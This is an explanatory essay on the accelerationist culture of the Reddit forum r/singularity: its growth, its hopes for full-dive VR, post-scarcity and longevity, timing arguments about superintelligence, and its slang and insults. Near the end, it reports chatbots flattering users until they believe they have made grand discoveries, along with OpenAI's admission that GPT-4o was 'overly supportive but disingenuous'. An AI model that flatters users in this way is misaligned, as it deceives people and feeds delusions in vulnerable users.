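# The techno-optimist and accelerationist culture of r/singularity

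## What is r/singularity, and how optimistic is it now?

r/singularity is a forum on the website Reddit with about four million members. Its subject is the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. Many of the regulars who write there look forward to that point and want it soon, since they expect abundance, very long lives and fully immersive virtual reality to follow. The forum opened in 2008, fourteen years before effective accelerationism (e/acc), a pro-technology movement with some of the same hopes, began on Twitter (now X).

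Reddit hosts more than 100,000 active communities of this kind, called subreddits, each with its own topic. About 127 million people visited the site each day in early 2026, by Reddit's own count. Anyone with an account can usually post links, pictures or text and comment on other people's posts. Users vote posts up or down, and the votes largely determine which posts appear at the top. Volunteer moderators write the rules and remove whatever breaks them. Users become members by clicking a "join" button, which adds the forum's posts to their feed. They don't have to believe in the singularity or write anything. ARRG, a University of Alabama site about Reddit, compares subscribers to the followers of an account on other platforms.

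### Where the idea comes from

The term goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which they discussed technology accelerating toward some "essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The image comes from physics, where a singularity is a point at which the usual equations stop working. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the idea in a 1993 essay and expected the singularity before 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which put the date at 2045.

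Most versions of the singularity depend on a feedback loop that believers call an intelligence explosion. Once a machine is better than people at designing machines, it can design a better one, which can do the same, and the process might run quickly and stop only far above the human level. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, reduces the concept to acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He also asks which singularity people mean, because the superior minds could be machines or people who have amplified their own intelligence. Vinge had allowed for both possibilities.

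Members constantly use the abbreviations AGI and ASI. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. ASI, artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any person. In the usual account, AGI comes first and improves itself into ASI, and members argue about how long that will take. The amplified-human route connects the forum to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as aging. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), promises of immortality and of a coming great change give talk about superintelligence "clear religious undertones".

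The word "singularity" has attracted worried people as well as hopeful ones. According to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), the Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit, gave up its annual summit and brand to Singularity University in the early 2010s and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of human-level AI. Industry leaders have since adopted the word too. In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared that we are already in the singularity, according to the notes for DAIR's *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Episode 85*, a podcast critical of the industry.

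### How the forum describes itself

r/singularity was created on 28 January 2008, according to *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025). Its one-line description covers everything to do with the singularity and related topics such as AI and human enhancement. In a longer statement displayed beside the posts in spring 2024, the moderators wrote that the community studies the creation of superintelligence and predicts it "in the near future". They added that "deliberate action ought to be taken to ensure that the Singularity benefits humanity".

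That last clause suggests that the forum does more than cheer for the technology, because people who thought a good outcome was automatic would have no reason to write it. But the moderators did not specify the action or take a position on whether development should go faster or slower. An accelerationist (here, someone who wants AI development to go as fast as possible) and a researcher who wants a pause could both agree with the text.

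The front page on one day in April 2024 had the same mixture. One member had posted a remark by Altman about curing every disease and creating more abundance, and another had posted a commentator's forecast of AGI within the year and ASI soon after. A third asked whether people would treat robots with moral respect. But a long post argued that conversations with an AI should have the same legal protection as conversations with a doctor, because companies and prosecutors would otherwise misuse them. Another post called for laws against the abuse of brain data.

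### Four million members, most of them recent

The best growth figures come from The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, a page in a third-party directory of online communities.

| Period | Members gained |
|---|---|
| 2013–2021 | 129,000 |
| 2022 | no entry |
| 2023 | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 1.8 million |
| 2025 | 342,000 |
| 2026, to November | 223,000 |

The first row is the sum of nine yearly figures, none above 42,000. Those 129,000 people are about 3% of the roughly 4.0 million members in late 2026, so about 97% joined after 2021. This calculation is rough because the index starts five years after the forum did, and its rounded gains add up to slightly more than the present total. Still, it fits well with separate counts. The forum had 955,000 members in mid-2023 and 2,264,966 in spring 2024, and another directory, Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, showed 3,809,357 in January 2026.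 The 2023 figure probably includes the missing 2022 gains, which would leave the 97% unchanged.

Nobody seems to have studied why r/singularity in particular grew in 2023 and 2024, but the timing makes a surge of interest in AI the obvious explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the middle of 2023 the forum had about 826,000 more members than in 2021. Across 39 AI-related subreddits, Pessianzadeh and colleagues found that posts about generative AI increased from late 2022 onward, peaking around big model releases.

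A change to Google's search rankings may also have contributed to the second wave of growth, though it came too late to explain the first. The change favored forums and nearly tripled Reddit's readership, from 132 million visitors in August 2023 to 346 million in April 2024, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Other AI forums grew as well. The Hive Index's *About r/ArtificialInteligence* (the misspelling is in the forum's name) shows gains of 24,000 members in 2021, 289,000 in 2023 and 757,000 in 2024. A large part of the growth was therefore probably shared across AI forums, and many of the newcomers may have come for chatbot news with no prior interest in Kurzweil.

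Growth has since slowed to about 240,000 subscribers in the past year. All these numbers count subscribers, including people who joined in 2023 and never returned. Most of r/singularity's subscribers joined during two unusual years. In September 2025, Reddit replaced the member totals on subreddit pages with counts of visitors and contributions. Its announcement said subscriber numbers were "often a measure of a subreddit's age and not current activity" (quoted in Tubefilter, 2025).

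### How optimistic is it today?

No representative survey of the members appears to exist. The evidence consists of threads and a few people's interpretations of them, and it is biased in known ways. Members tend to upvote jokes and news. In the Hive Index's small sample for November 2026, 20 of the 67 posts under the main labels were memes or "shitposting" (deliberately silly posts), including several jokes about the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Authors and moderators also delete old posts, and researchers often exclude what remains of them, as Pessianzadeh and colleagues did to protect privacy. Members who only read leave no posts to study. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) used r/singularity and ten other subreddits in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, and they caution that people who post on Reddit may not be representative of other AI users.

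Only one study measures r/singularity's mood separately, and it is now out of date. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collected 33,912 comments about AI from 388 subreddits in the six months after ChatGPT's release. r/singularity supplied the most, with 6,797 comments by 2,674 people. The study used ChatGPT to label each comment positive, neutral or negative. Positive comments outnumbered negative ones on r/singularity, r/OpenAI and r/ChatGPT, and the reverse was true on r/technology and r/Futurology. The text of the study does not give the size of the gap.

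This result has several limits. When two of the researchers labeled 200 comments by hand, ChatGPT's labels had an F1 score of 0.7, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so a fair number of individual labels were wrong. A happy comment about a new plug-in also counts as positive, whatever its author thinks about superintelligence. Qi and colleagues found that the technology-centered forums as a group, where r/singularity provided 44% of the comments, used more positive and more negative language than the other forums did, with a larger difference for negative language. About three quarters of today's r/singularity members joined after the study ended.

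Pessianzadeh and colleagues extended the measurement to June 2025 and found trust in generative AI in 31% of posts and distrust in 26%. However, those shares combine posts from all 39 forums, and someone can trust a chatbot's answers without hoping for a singularity.

The first hint of a shift comes from early 2025, in a comment on LessWrong, a forum where many writers worry about catastrophic AI. A user called Convolutions wrote that r/singularity had become "much more safety-pilled compared to six months ago", meaning that more of its users took the dangers seriously, and welcomed this change in "traditionally very accelerationist communities". This is one person's impression, not based on any count. The comment also appeared under a post titled "Everywhere I Look, I See Kat Woods", named after an energetic AI safety campaigner, so a few prolific posters may have changed how the subreddit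 looked without changing what most of its readers thought.

Turnover could have the same effect. If hundreds of thousands of people join because AI is in the news, the average opinion moves even if no existing member changes their mind. Some enthusiasts noticed and left for stricter forums such as r/accelerate. Notifier lists a breakaway community of only 125 members whose founders bar "neutrals" and complain that r/singularity and similar forums "became overpopulated". The founders are hostile and have a rival forum to promote, but their account agrees with the LessWrong comment about the direction of change.

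The fullest recent picture comes from *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, a pseudonymous piece in the newsletter The Lurk Report, based on a reading of a month of threads in spring 2026. Robotics drew the most attention, with 26 posts, more than 48,000 upvotes and over 8,700 comments. A robot that had beaten the human time for a half-marathon got the biggest reaction. But in a thread about Figure AI's production of humanoid robots, a commenter wrote that building them was one thing and "making them reliably complete tasks in the real world is another". Under a video of Boston Dynamics' Atlas doing acrobatics, someone asked the company to "show it doing laundry and folding clothes".

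Members also asked for proof in other threads that month. One of the biggest threads was about Hollywood being "so screwed", but in another, about supposedly Pixar-quality animation, viewers pointed out that a bird seemed to be mouthing the wrong lines. Members also argued over whether an AI-assisted solution to a mathematical problem should change their forecasts. The newsletter author thought arguments about evidence had replaced the old one between accelerationists and skeptics. The author chose which comments to quote, so it is unclear how common each view was, but the vote totals at least show which posts were popular.

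People who ask for proof can still be very hopeful. Someone who is tired of robot backflips and wants to see laundry folded still wants the robot, and probably wants it sooner than most people do. A clearer sign of unease in the review is a thread about drones and ground robots seizing enemy positions, where one commenter thought "terminators" were still far off but that "a new era of warfare" had begun.

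## What future do its optimists hope for?

Besides robots that can fold laundry, optimists on r/singularity often discuss hopes for simulated worlds that feel as real as this one, an economy in which nobody has to work, and medicine that outpaces aging. In most versions of this future, AI overtakes human researchers and then does the remaining research itself. The threads don't show how many members share each hope.

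### Full-dive virtual reality

Full-dive virtual reality (FDVR) is a simulated world fed to all the senses, usually imagined as working through a brain interface. It would add touch, smell, taste and balance to the sight and sound that today's headsets provide. It would also intercept the signals that normally move the body, so someone who decided to run would run in the simulation while their body lay still.

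The idea of fully immersive virtual reality comes largely from fiction. Characters in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) "jack in" to cyberspace, and players in the Japanese series *Sword Art Online* wear a helmet to enter a virtual world, which the story calls a full dive. Kurzweil predicted that the technology would become real, with microscopic machines in the brain supplying the sensations. Future Timeline, a futurist website with its own forum, relied mainly on Kurzweil when it predicted that the technology would arrive in 2039.

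The site's administrator, wjfox, later called that date highly unlikely in *Virtual Reality (VR) and Full-Immersion Virtual Reality (FIVR)*. The brain has nearly 100 billion neurons and a barrier that keeps foreign objects out. Computers the size of blood cells might not exist until the late 2040s, and vast numbers of them would then have to work together in real time. wjfox also doubted that many people would accept such an invasive procedure when the images in goggles could already look almost real.

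The abbreviation FDVR seems to be local to r/singularity. In *Thoughts on FDVR*, the student blogger vatsadev wrote that "no one but r/singularity calls it FDVR" and that searches for the term kept leading back there. vatsadev had also never heard a professor claim to be working toward it. This is only one person's search, but it is consistent with Future Timeline's use of a different abbreviation. Researchers work on parts of the problem, such as brain implants and touch feedback, under other names.

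The blogger vatsadev found some of the forum's predictions "rather insane", especially those that combined ASI, nanobots and a brain chip. Vatsadev preferred improving one sense at a time over two or three decades, with better headsets, layered sound, artificial smells, suits that press on the skin and floors made of small moving tiles. The blogger thought taste could mostly be left until later, since players would not be eating real food.

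In January 2024, r/singularity member 3ntrope (2024) made a similar case, complaining that futurists disregarded the obstacles to full dive and writing that it could "easily be 50-100 years away". 3ntrope argued that experimenting on people's brains without a medical need would be considered unethical in most countries, so the technology could advance only slowly. As a substitute, 3ntrope recommended a headset as sharp and wide as human vision, gloves that push back, and a treadmill that lets the user walk in any direction, adding that a good headset and a moving seat already came close for flying and racing games.

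The usual reply is that superintelligence would shorten the research. A participant in wjfox's thread wrote that the full version would not arrive within twenty years, "barring AGI". AI could plausibly speed up a lot of the work, including decoding brain signals and designing safer electrodes. It could cut a fifty-year timeline considerably and still leave more than two years, because some steps depend on more than intelligence. Surgeons have to implant the device, unless somebody finds a way around surgery. Volunteers have to live with it for years before anyone knows whether it keeps working. Regulators must decide how much risk a healthy person may take for entertainment, and a more intelligent machine can't settle that for them. An accurate simulation of the brain might replace some trials, but researchers would first have to check it against real patients.

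Members keep asking this question. In a 2026 thread that the aggregator PulseAugur copied as *AI Acceleration Fuels Speculation on Immersive Virtual Reality Timelines*, one asked when AI's current acceleration would bring "some sort of BCI [brain-computer interface] system you plug into your brain". The wording implies that AI progress determines when the technology arrives, which 3ntrope had disputed. The idea also has some support in the industry. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that at least some people would probably decide to "plug in".

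Even people who like the idea worry about living with it. Another participant on Future Timeline feared that people would use it to escape from their lives, and wanted limits that would force them to spend time in the physical world. In vatsadev's bad scenario, advertising is constant and one company "controls and overprices everything".

### Post-scarcity, and who would own it

Concern about ownership is even stronger in the forum's economic threads. In a post-scarcity economy, machines would make most goods so cheaply that people would not need to work to live well. Optimists argue that much of the price of a meal or a house goes to wages, either directly or further up the supply chain. If AI does the office work and robots do the physical work, including building more robots, prices should fall toward the cost of energy, materials and land.

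The same machines would take away the wages people now use to buy things. Universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, is supposed to solve this. Governments would fund it by taxing the automated economy. Some things, such as houses in popular neighborhoods, would still be scarce, and a basic income might just push up their prices.

In spring 2026 members criticized the plan for a different reason. In a thread about Altman and UBI covered by The Lurk Report, a commenter wrote that "UBI would be insufficient if 20 people owned everything" and called for collective ownership of the world's enterprises to prevent a catastrophic concentration of power. The Lurk Report suggested that the forum's economic anxiety was shifting from income toward ownership, and also cited a joke thread in which the AI company Anthropic reached 100% of world GDP in 21 months.

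The objection is good, because whoever pays a basic income can also reduce it. Workers today can strike, but a strike achieves little once nobody needs the work. Shareholders have a legal claim on profits and usually a vote. Collective ownership would therefore give people some power as well as money, although a government strong enough to abolish a payment might be able to seize shares too.

In an older r/singularity thread, one user argued that control over AI would snowball until everyone else lived at the whim of whichever system was on top. PhilosophusFuturum gave the optimistic answer that technology is "the great equalizer", since a middle-class person today lives better than a medieval king. That is a fair point about living standards, but people can be comfortable and still have no say, so it doesn't do much to address the 2026 commenter's worry about power.

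Altman has said that distributing access to superintelligence widely is critically important. The commenter was asking for more than access, since people can subscribe to a service without owning any of it. By April 2026 members were also discussing OpenAI's "post-UBI" ideas about the economics of superintelligence, according to *r/singularity 24h High-Signal Summary* (sintspiden, 2026). The company, too, was therefore looking beyond a monthly check.

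### Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity (LEV) is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of life expectancy per calendar year. A series of treatments could reach it without any one of them curing aging, as long as each arrives before the next disease would kill the patient. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, imagines a child of the 1950s who is saved by the new polio vaccine, later takes statins for high cholesterol, and so lives long enough to get a modern cancer treatment.

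Suppose someone has 30 years left to live, and medical progress adds 0.25 years to their life expectancy every calendar year. Their remaining time then shrinks by 0.75 years annually, so after *t* years they have 30 − 0.75*t* left, which reaches zero after 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 years. Other rates give very different results.

| Years gained per calendar year | Time until the 30 years run out |
|---|---|
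| 0 | 30 years |
| 0.25 | 40 years |
| 0.5 | 60 years |
| 0.9 | 300 years |
| 1 or more | never |

Most of the benefit comes near the threshold, where going from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 240 years. "Never" applies to averages, and accidents would still kill people.

In *Escape Velocity*, the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) estimated how fast medicine would have to improve to offset aging. At the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age, so death rates at every age would have to fall by about 10% a year. He compared aging to a fall from a cliff, and medicine to a jet pack that only delays the landing unless it is strong enough to lift the wearer. He calculated that if medicine kept up the 10% pace, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150. He thought effective therapies for people were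 at least 25 years away, and possibly 100.

Current progress is far below the threshold. Steele puts the gain at a couple of months of life expectancy per year, or about 0.17 years. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six methods to forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. In the best-performing countries, life expectancy rose by an average of 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born from 1939 to 2000, the forecast gain is 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and no birth year is forecast to live to 100 on average.

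These figures measure life expectancy at birth, so they don't apply directly to the example of the person with 30 years left. More than half of the slowdown comes from children under five, whose death rates were already so low that they had little room to fall. In Switzerland, improvements after the age of 60 added 0.11 years per birth year in the earlier period and should add 0.09 in the later one. The slowdown is therefore less discouraging than it looks for an adult hoping to reach LEV, but the gains at older ages were small even before it.

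Forecasts of this kind can miss a breakthrough. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) reports that many people in the 1960s thought medicine had few gains left to make, shortly before large improvements in heart disease. Longevity is still improving in parts of Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland.

Optimists expect AI to supply the next breakthrough. Steele quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, a speed-up of between 5 and 20 times. If life expectancy responded in proportion, a gain of two months a year would rise to between 10 and 40 months. LEV requires 12 months a year, which is near the bottom of that range.

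The calculation assumes that discoveries turn into longer lives as quickly as laboratories make them. 3ntrope's point about human trials applies here too, and the most direct way to test whether a drug lengthens life is to wait and see how long the people taking it live. But the ethical barrier is lower than for FDVR, because sick people have a medical reason to volunteer.

Some of the trials are impressive. In one that Steele describes, 10 of 12 people with type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin injections after receiving cells grown from stem cells. Researchers have also begun to test whether they can make old cells behave like young ones in a living person. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a doctor injected a substance called ER-100 into the left eye of a man with advanced glaucoma. These results support hope for better treatment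 of particular diseases, but a trial in one eye provides little evidence about rejuvenating a whole body, which is a much larger task.

### The argument for hurrying

People who die too soon will miss all of this, including FDVR and a life without work. For a 75-year-old, LEV in 2035 might come in time, while LEV in 2060 would probably be too late. On this view, every delay means more deaths. Alex P, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the attitude "exceedingly common" in longevity circles, where people were excited about AI curing aging and dismissed safety concerns. That is one person's impression of a neighboring community, but it describes the reasoning well.

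The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the most careful version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but could also die without it. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and have a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years.

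Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

Even at a risk of 96%, just under the 97% limit, people might do better by waiting than by launching. Suppose the risk today is 20%. At the current death rate, about 0.75% of the people now alive would die during a year's delay. Waiting a year would still save lives on average if the extra safety work cut the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, to below 19.4%. Bostrom's model uses a higher death rate, one in 40 a year, which raises the required cut to about two points. Nobody knows how much a year of safety research would reduce the risk, and much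 of the disagreement is about that number.

Bostrom's own conclusions are more cautious than "as fast as possible". For many settings of his model, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. The best delay is usually a few years at most, but it is longer when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he posted online opens with a reminder that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall.

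The largest of those factors is everyone who has not been born yet. Bostrom counts only people alive today, and Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000, though this is a guess. Strangely, the formula would also justify a plan that killed 97 of every 100 people for certain and gave the other three 1,400 years each, because 4,200 years of life is more than 4,000.

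Haggstrom's best objection is that a handful of companies would be deciding for everybody, whereas a heart patient consents only to their own operation. Haggstrom thinks developers should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Neither the surgery comparison nor the wish to live long enough to see the singularity adequately resolves this objection.

Some members take the danger seriously and still don't want to stop. PhilosophusFuturum wrote that transhumanists "care deeply" about preventing a disaster and that many of them work on the control problem, the task of keeping a superintelligent AI aligned with human interests. PhilosophusFuturum also thought a ban was unrealistic, because AGI is crucial to national security and every country would expect the ban to fail and carry on with the research. If so, a pause would lead to more deaths and add little safety.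 But this argument would fail if governments found a way to check on one another. Alex P suggests that ordinary progress against aging would make people less afraid of missing out, and so more willing to slow AI down.

### Is this a religion?

The combination of immortality, abundance and a great change within one's own lifetime reminds many people of religion. In *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine*, Wiesing (2025) argues that some scientists, executives and politicians console themselves for the shortness of life, compared with the history of the world, by expecting a new stage of humanity before they die. They can improve their chances of seeing it by living longer, as Kurzweil tries to do by taking numerous pills, or by further speeding up research that is already accelerating. Wiesing sees this as a copy of the early Christian belief that the last judgment would come within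 believers' lifetimes. The essay also lists dates by which people promised to defeat cancer, including 1976, 2015 and 2020.

According to *Blessed by the algorithm* (Singler, 2020), Robert Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) suggests that AI can play the part of a single god in stories about the end of the world, an event the Bible treats as hopeful. Singler is wary of saying that AI simply fills a gap left by God, because this reduces religion to a need. Singler studied 181 tweets containing the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", in which jokes, metaphors and sincere claims were hard to separate. The same is true of posts on r/singularity, where memes are popular.

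The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded an AI church. He closed it in 2021, gave its remaining $172,000 or so to a civil rights fund and announced a revival in 2023, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*.

PhilosophusFuturum, who suspected another member of comparing transhumanism to religion, granted that it might be a substitute faith for some people and that both promise immortality. But PhilosophusFuturum argued that transhumanism is a school of philosophy and, unlike religions, doesn't claim that gods exist or explain how the world began. The other member called this a straw man and said the real issue was reckless technology. Outside the forum, Singularity Weblog's *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* went further and called the singularity atheist, arguing that science would create real powers in place of God's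 imaginary ones.

These answers work against the charge that singularity believers worship something supernatural. They work less well against Wiesing, who is writing about consolation, because a person can take consolation from a forecast without believing in a god. The resemblance to religion doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, since a comforting hope can also be correct. How people react when the evidence goes against them is a better test, and the record there is mixed. Promises to cure cancer have repeatedly been given new dates, but 3ntrope told fellow enthusiasts that full dive might not come in their lifetimes, and wjfox, who admires Kurzweil, set out to rewrite the 2039 prediction.

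## What do its slogans and insults mean?

"Feel the AGI", a cheer that r/singularity members post in response to new AI models, began as an almost religious chant at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and its chief scientist until 2024, "is said to have led chants" of it at team meetings, according to MIT Technology Review. The story probably comes from *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023), an article in The Atlantic. The article reported that he led the chant at the company's 2022 holiday party and that employees made an emoji of the phrase for their internal chat.

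Sutskever was also frightened of AGI. The same article describes him commissioning a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, one that doesn't do what people intended, and burning it at a company retreat. At a meeting in the summer of 2023, he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and a researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Sutskever replied that OpenAI would definitely build one before releasing AGI, but nobody would have to go in. *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"* (Al-Sibai) reports that two other people at the meeting confirmed he had mentioned a bunker. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) explains that he thought governments would want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection. The researcher who had interrupted him counted him among those who expected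 AGI to bring "literally a rapture".

At OpenAI, someone who "felt the AGI" took its arrival seriously and might be thrilled, terrified or both. Reddit users mostly use the phrase without the fear. Nobody seems to have documented how it reached Reddit. It suits reactions to a new model partly because people can't agree on what counts as AGI. MIT Technology Review lists proposed definitions that require a machine to learn, to earn money, or to have a body and perhaps make coffee. A member who watches a new model solve a problem that the last one couldn't solve can "feel" AGI without claiming that the model meets any of these definitions. When sincere, the phrase means roughly "this makes me think we're close". It can also be sarcastic, for instance under a screenshot of a chatbot failing to count the letters in a word.

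The wider AI audience online treats releases as events. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes rumors from August 2026, when one person wrote "Dario is cooking something.." about Anthropic's chief executive and AI news accounts passed on gossip with siren emojis. After an OpenAI employee posted about its coding tool, Codex, some people tried to predict the release date of the company's Astra model using numerology. Some of those posting realized they might be overdoing it.

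When GPT-5 fell short of expectations in the summer of 2025, believers moved their AGI dates back and kept believing. MIT Technology Review compares this to the way conspiracy theories survive failed predictions. The comparison seems unfair here, because moving a date back is a reasonable response to one weak model. It would look like conspiracy thinking only if no number of weak models could make believers doubt that AGI was coming.

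### "Accelerate"

Members who comment only "accelerate" usually mean that they want AI to arrive sooner. Among people who already agree, the word is more like a greeting that shows which side the writer is on. Nobody appears to have counted how often members use it in each way.

Outsiders are most likely to find "accelerate" callous when it is a reply to bad news. Suppose someone posts that a company has replaced half its staff with AI, and the first answer is "accelerate". The writer may sincerely think that a halfway stage is the most dangerous one. A government can ignore the unemployed when they are one worker in twenty, but probably not when they are most of the electorate, so on this view a fast transition would hurt less than a slow one. Believers also argue for hurrying because delay itself does harm. But the writer may instead be making a grim joke about their own job, and readers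 can't tell which from one word.

The sincere version of "accelerate" depends on governments responding. If the owners of the machines no longer need workers or their votes, a faster transition only brings a bad result sooner. *the slow death of the accelerationist*, an essay on LessWrong, describes enthusiasm fading for economic reasons. Students who once raved about each new GPT now dread looking for work, and a risk that people in tech used to dismiss as "hearsay and doomerism" has become real to them. This is one writer's account of a social circle, but it suggests why "accelerate" might be harder to say sincerely under a post about layoffs.

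"Accelerationism" also has an older and much darker political meaning. GNET's *Accelerationism* (2024), a report from a research network on extremism and technology, defines it as a range of philosophies that promote disruption to hasten the collapse of liberal democratic society. Its militant followers see violence as the only way to hasten that collapse. r/singularity's accelerationists want faster technology, and most of the futures they describe need working laboratories and power stations. The two meanings are closest when someone welcomes economic disruption because it might force a new system into being.

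### "Luddite", "decel" and "doomer"

The forum's insults are for people who don't want to accelerate AI development. A "luddite" dislikes or dismisses AI. A "decel", short for "decelerationist", wants to slow it down. According to Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, "decel" is presumably also a play on "incel", a name for men who resent being unable to find a sexual partner. A "doomer" thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe.

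Someone can hold one of these opinions without the others. Sutskever fears a rogue superintelligence, but he left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, which is trying to build a safe one, so he could be called a doomer but hardly a decel. Someone who wants a slower rollout so that workers can retrain is a decel, but may not expect a catastrophe. An illustrator may hate image generators for copying her style and have no opinion about superintelligence.

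Some of the targets hold opposing views. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI went to a conference in Berkeley where many people were "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI was coming soon. One was Nate Soares, who believes superintelligent AI will kill everyone. The writer placed him at the opposite end of the spectrum from skeptics who find AI practically useless. Soares therefore agrees with r/singularity's optimists about how powerful AI will become, but not about what it will do to people.

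Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's coauthor, is probably the best-known doomer. He has put the chance of catastrophe as high as 99.5%, and he wants an international ban, which makes him a decel too. Yet he also helped to start the AI race. People credit him with introducing the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of its first big backers. In 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else".

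Mockery blurs these distinctions. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes e/acc followers using the same words, dismissing people who worry about risk as "doomers" or "decels" whatever the risk is. Grouping these critics together lets someone answer the easiest objection and ignore the rest. If the illustrator complains that a company used her drawings without permission, somebody can reply that AI is obviously useful without addressing her complaint.

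The most readily available quoted examples of "luddite" come from a different forum, r/SlopcoreCirclejerk, which parodies AI's critics. In May 2026, brennan.day's */r/SlopcoreCirclejerk and the Men who are pro-AI* collected titles from it such as "Luddites prove they're fools once again..." and a thread on how to provoke "luddites" into upvoting bait. Users there also discussed posing as AI's opponents to make them look silly. One reader of the blog reasonably objected that a forum set up for mockery is a poor guide to what people are like. The examples show how the joke works better than they show how common it is, on r/singularity or elsewhere.

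Critics also think the insult gets the history wrong. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, a crime Parliament made punishable by death. Many were skilled machine operators. They objected to factory owners using new equipment to cut pay and get around established working conditions. Large strikes were very hard to organize at the time, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". The forum user irelephant reposted a passage from the blog Pluralistic saying that the Luddites "had no beef with the machines" and were fighting over who controlled them and who benefited.

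In this sense, the r/singularity member who wanted collective ownership as well as a basic income was making a Luddite argument. People who use "Luddite" as an insult assume that the long-run gain settles the matter, which the weavers disputed. A defender of the insult could argue that cheap cloth eventually made most people better off and that breaking the machines would have delayed this, but the gain came too late to help a weaver who lost his living in 1812.

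### When the insults become rules

Some forums use insults to define who may take part. r/accelerate, which was active by spring 2025, began as a pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative to forums its founders found too skeptical, including r/singularity, according to Latin Times (2025). Notifier's directory lists a forum, probably r/accelerate, with the description "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs aren't welcome!" and 30,911 members, less than 1% of r/singularity's total. The description also calls the forum "Techno-Accelerationist" and an "Epistemic Community", meaning a group that is supposed to be good at working out what is true.

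Skeptical communities have rules too. Zorz (2026) reported in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* that the moderators of r/opensource, a forum for freely shared software, barred AI projects in October 2026. That ban still lets people argue for AI, whereas r/accelerate's rule restricts opinions. The enthusiasm on r/accelerate's front page is therefore partly a result of moderation and is weak evidence of what AI users in general think.

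In 2025 the moderators also announced that they had quietly banned "over 100" users they called "schizoposters", and that more were turning up. These users believed they had made an incredible discovery, or had "created a god or become a god", according to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*. One moderator blamed chatbots, calling them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for excessive flattery).

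Latin Times adds that the forum called such people "Neural Howlround" posters, after a self-published paper about AI feedback loops. Howlround is the screech a microphone makes when it picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. Similarly, a user suggests a grand idea, the chatbot praises it, and the user returns with a grander one. OpenAI had already admitted that its GPT-4o model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

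The count comes from the moderators, who were judging posts, and "schizoposter" is another insult, not a diagnosis. Still, the bans show that r/accelerate doesn't accept every favorable claim about AI. Members can look forward to a superintelligence, but they may be banned for saying they have already met one in a chat window.

There is some tension between the two policies. The moderators complained that chatbots agree too readily, but banning "decels" also leaves members with fewer people who will disagree with them. Members can still argue about dates, benchmarks and which company is ahead. But the rules exclude the people most likely to notice if the whole forum is wrong about something more basic, such as whether speed is desirable.

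### Were the people they mock wrong?

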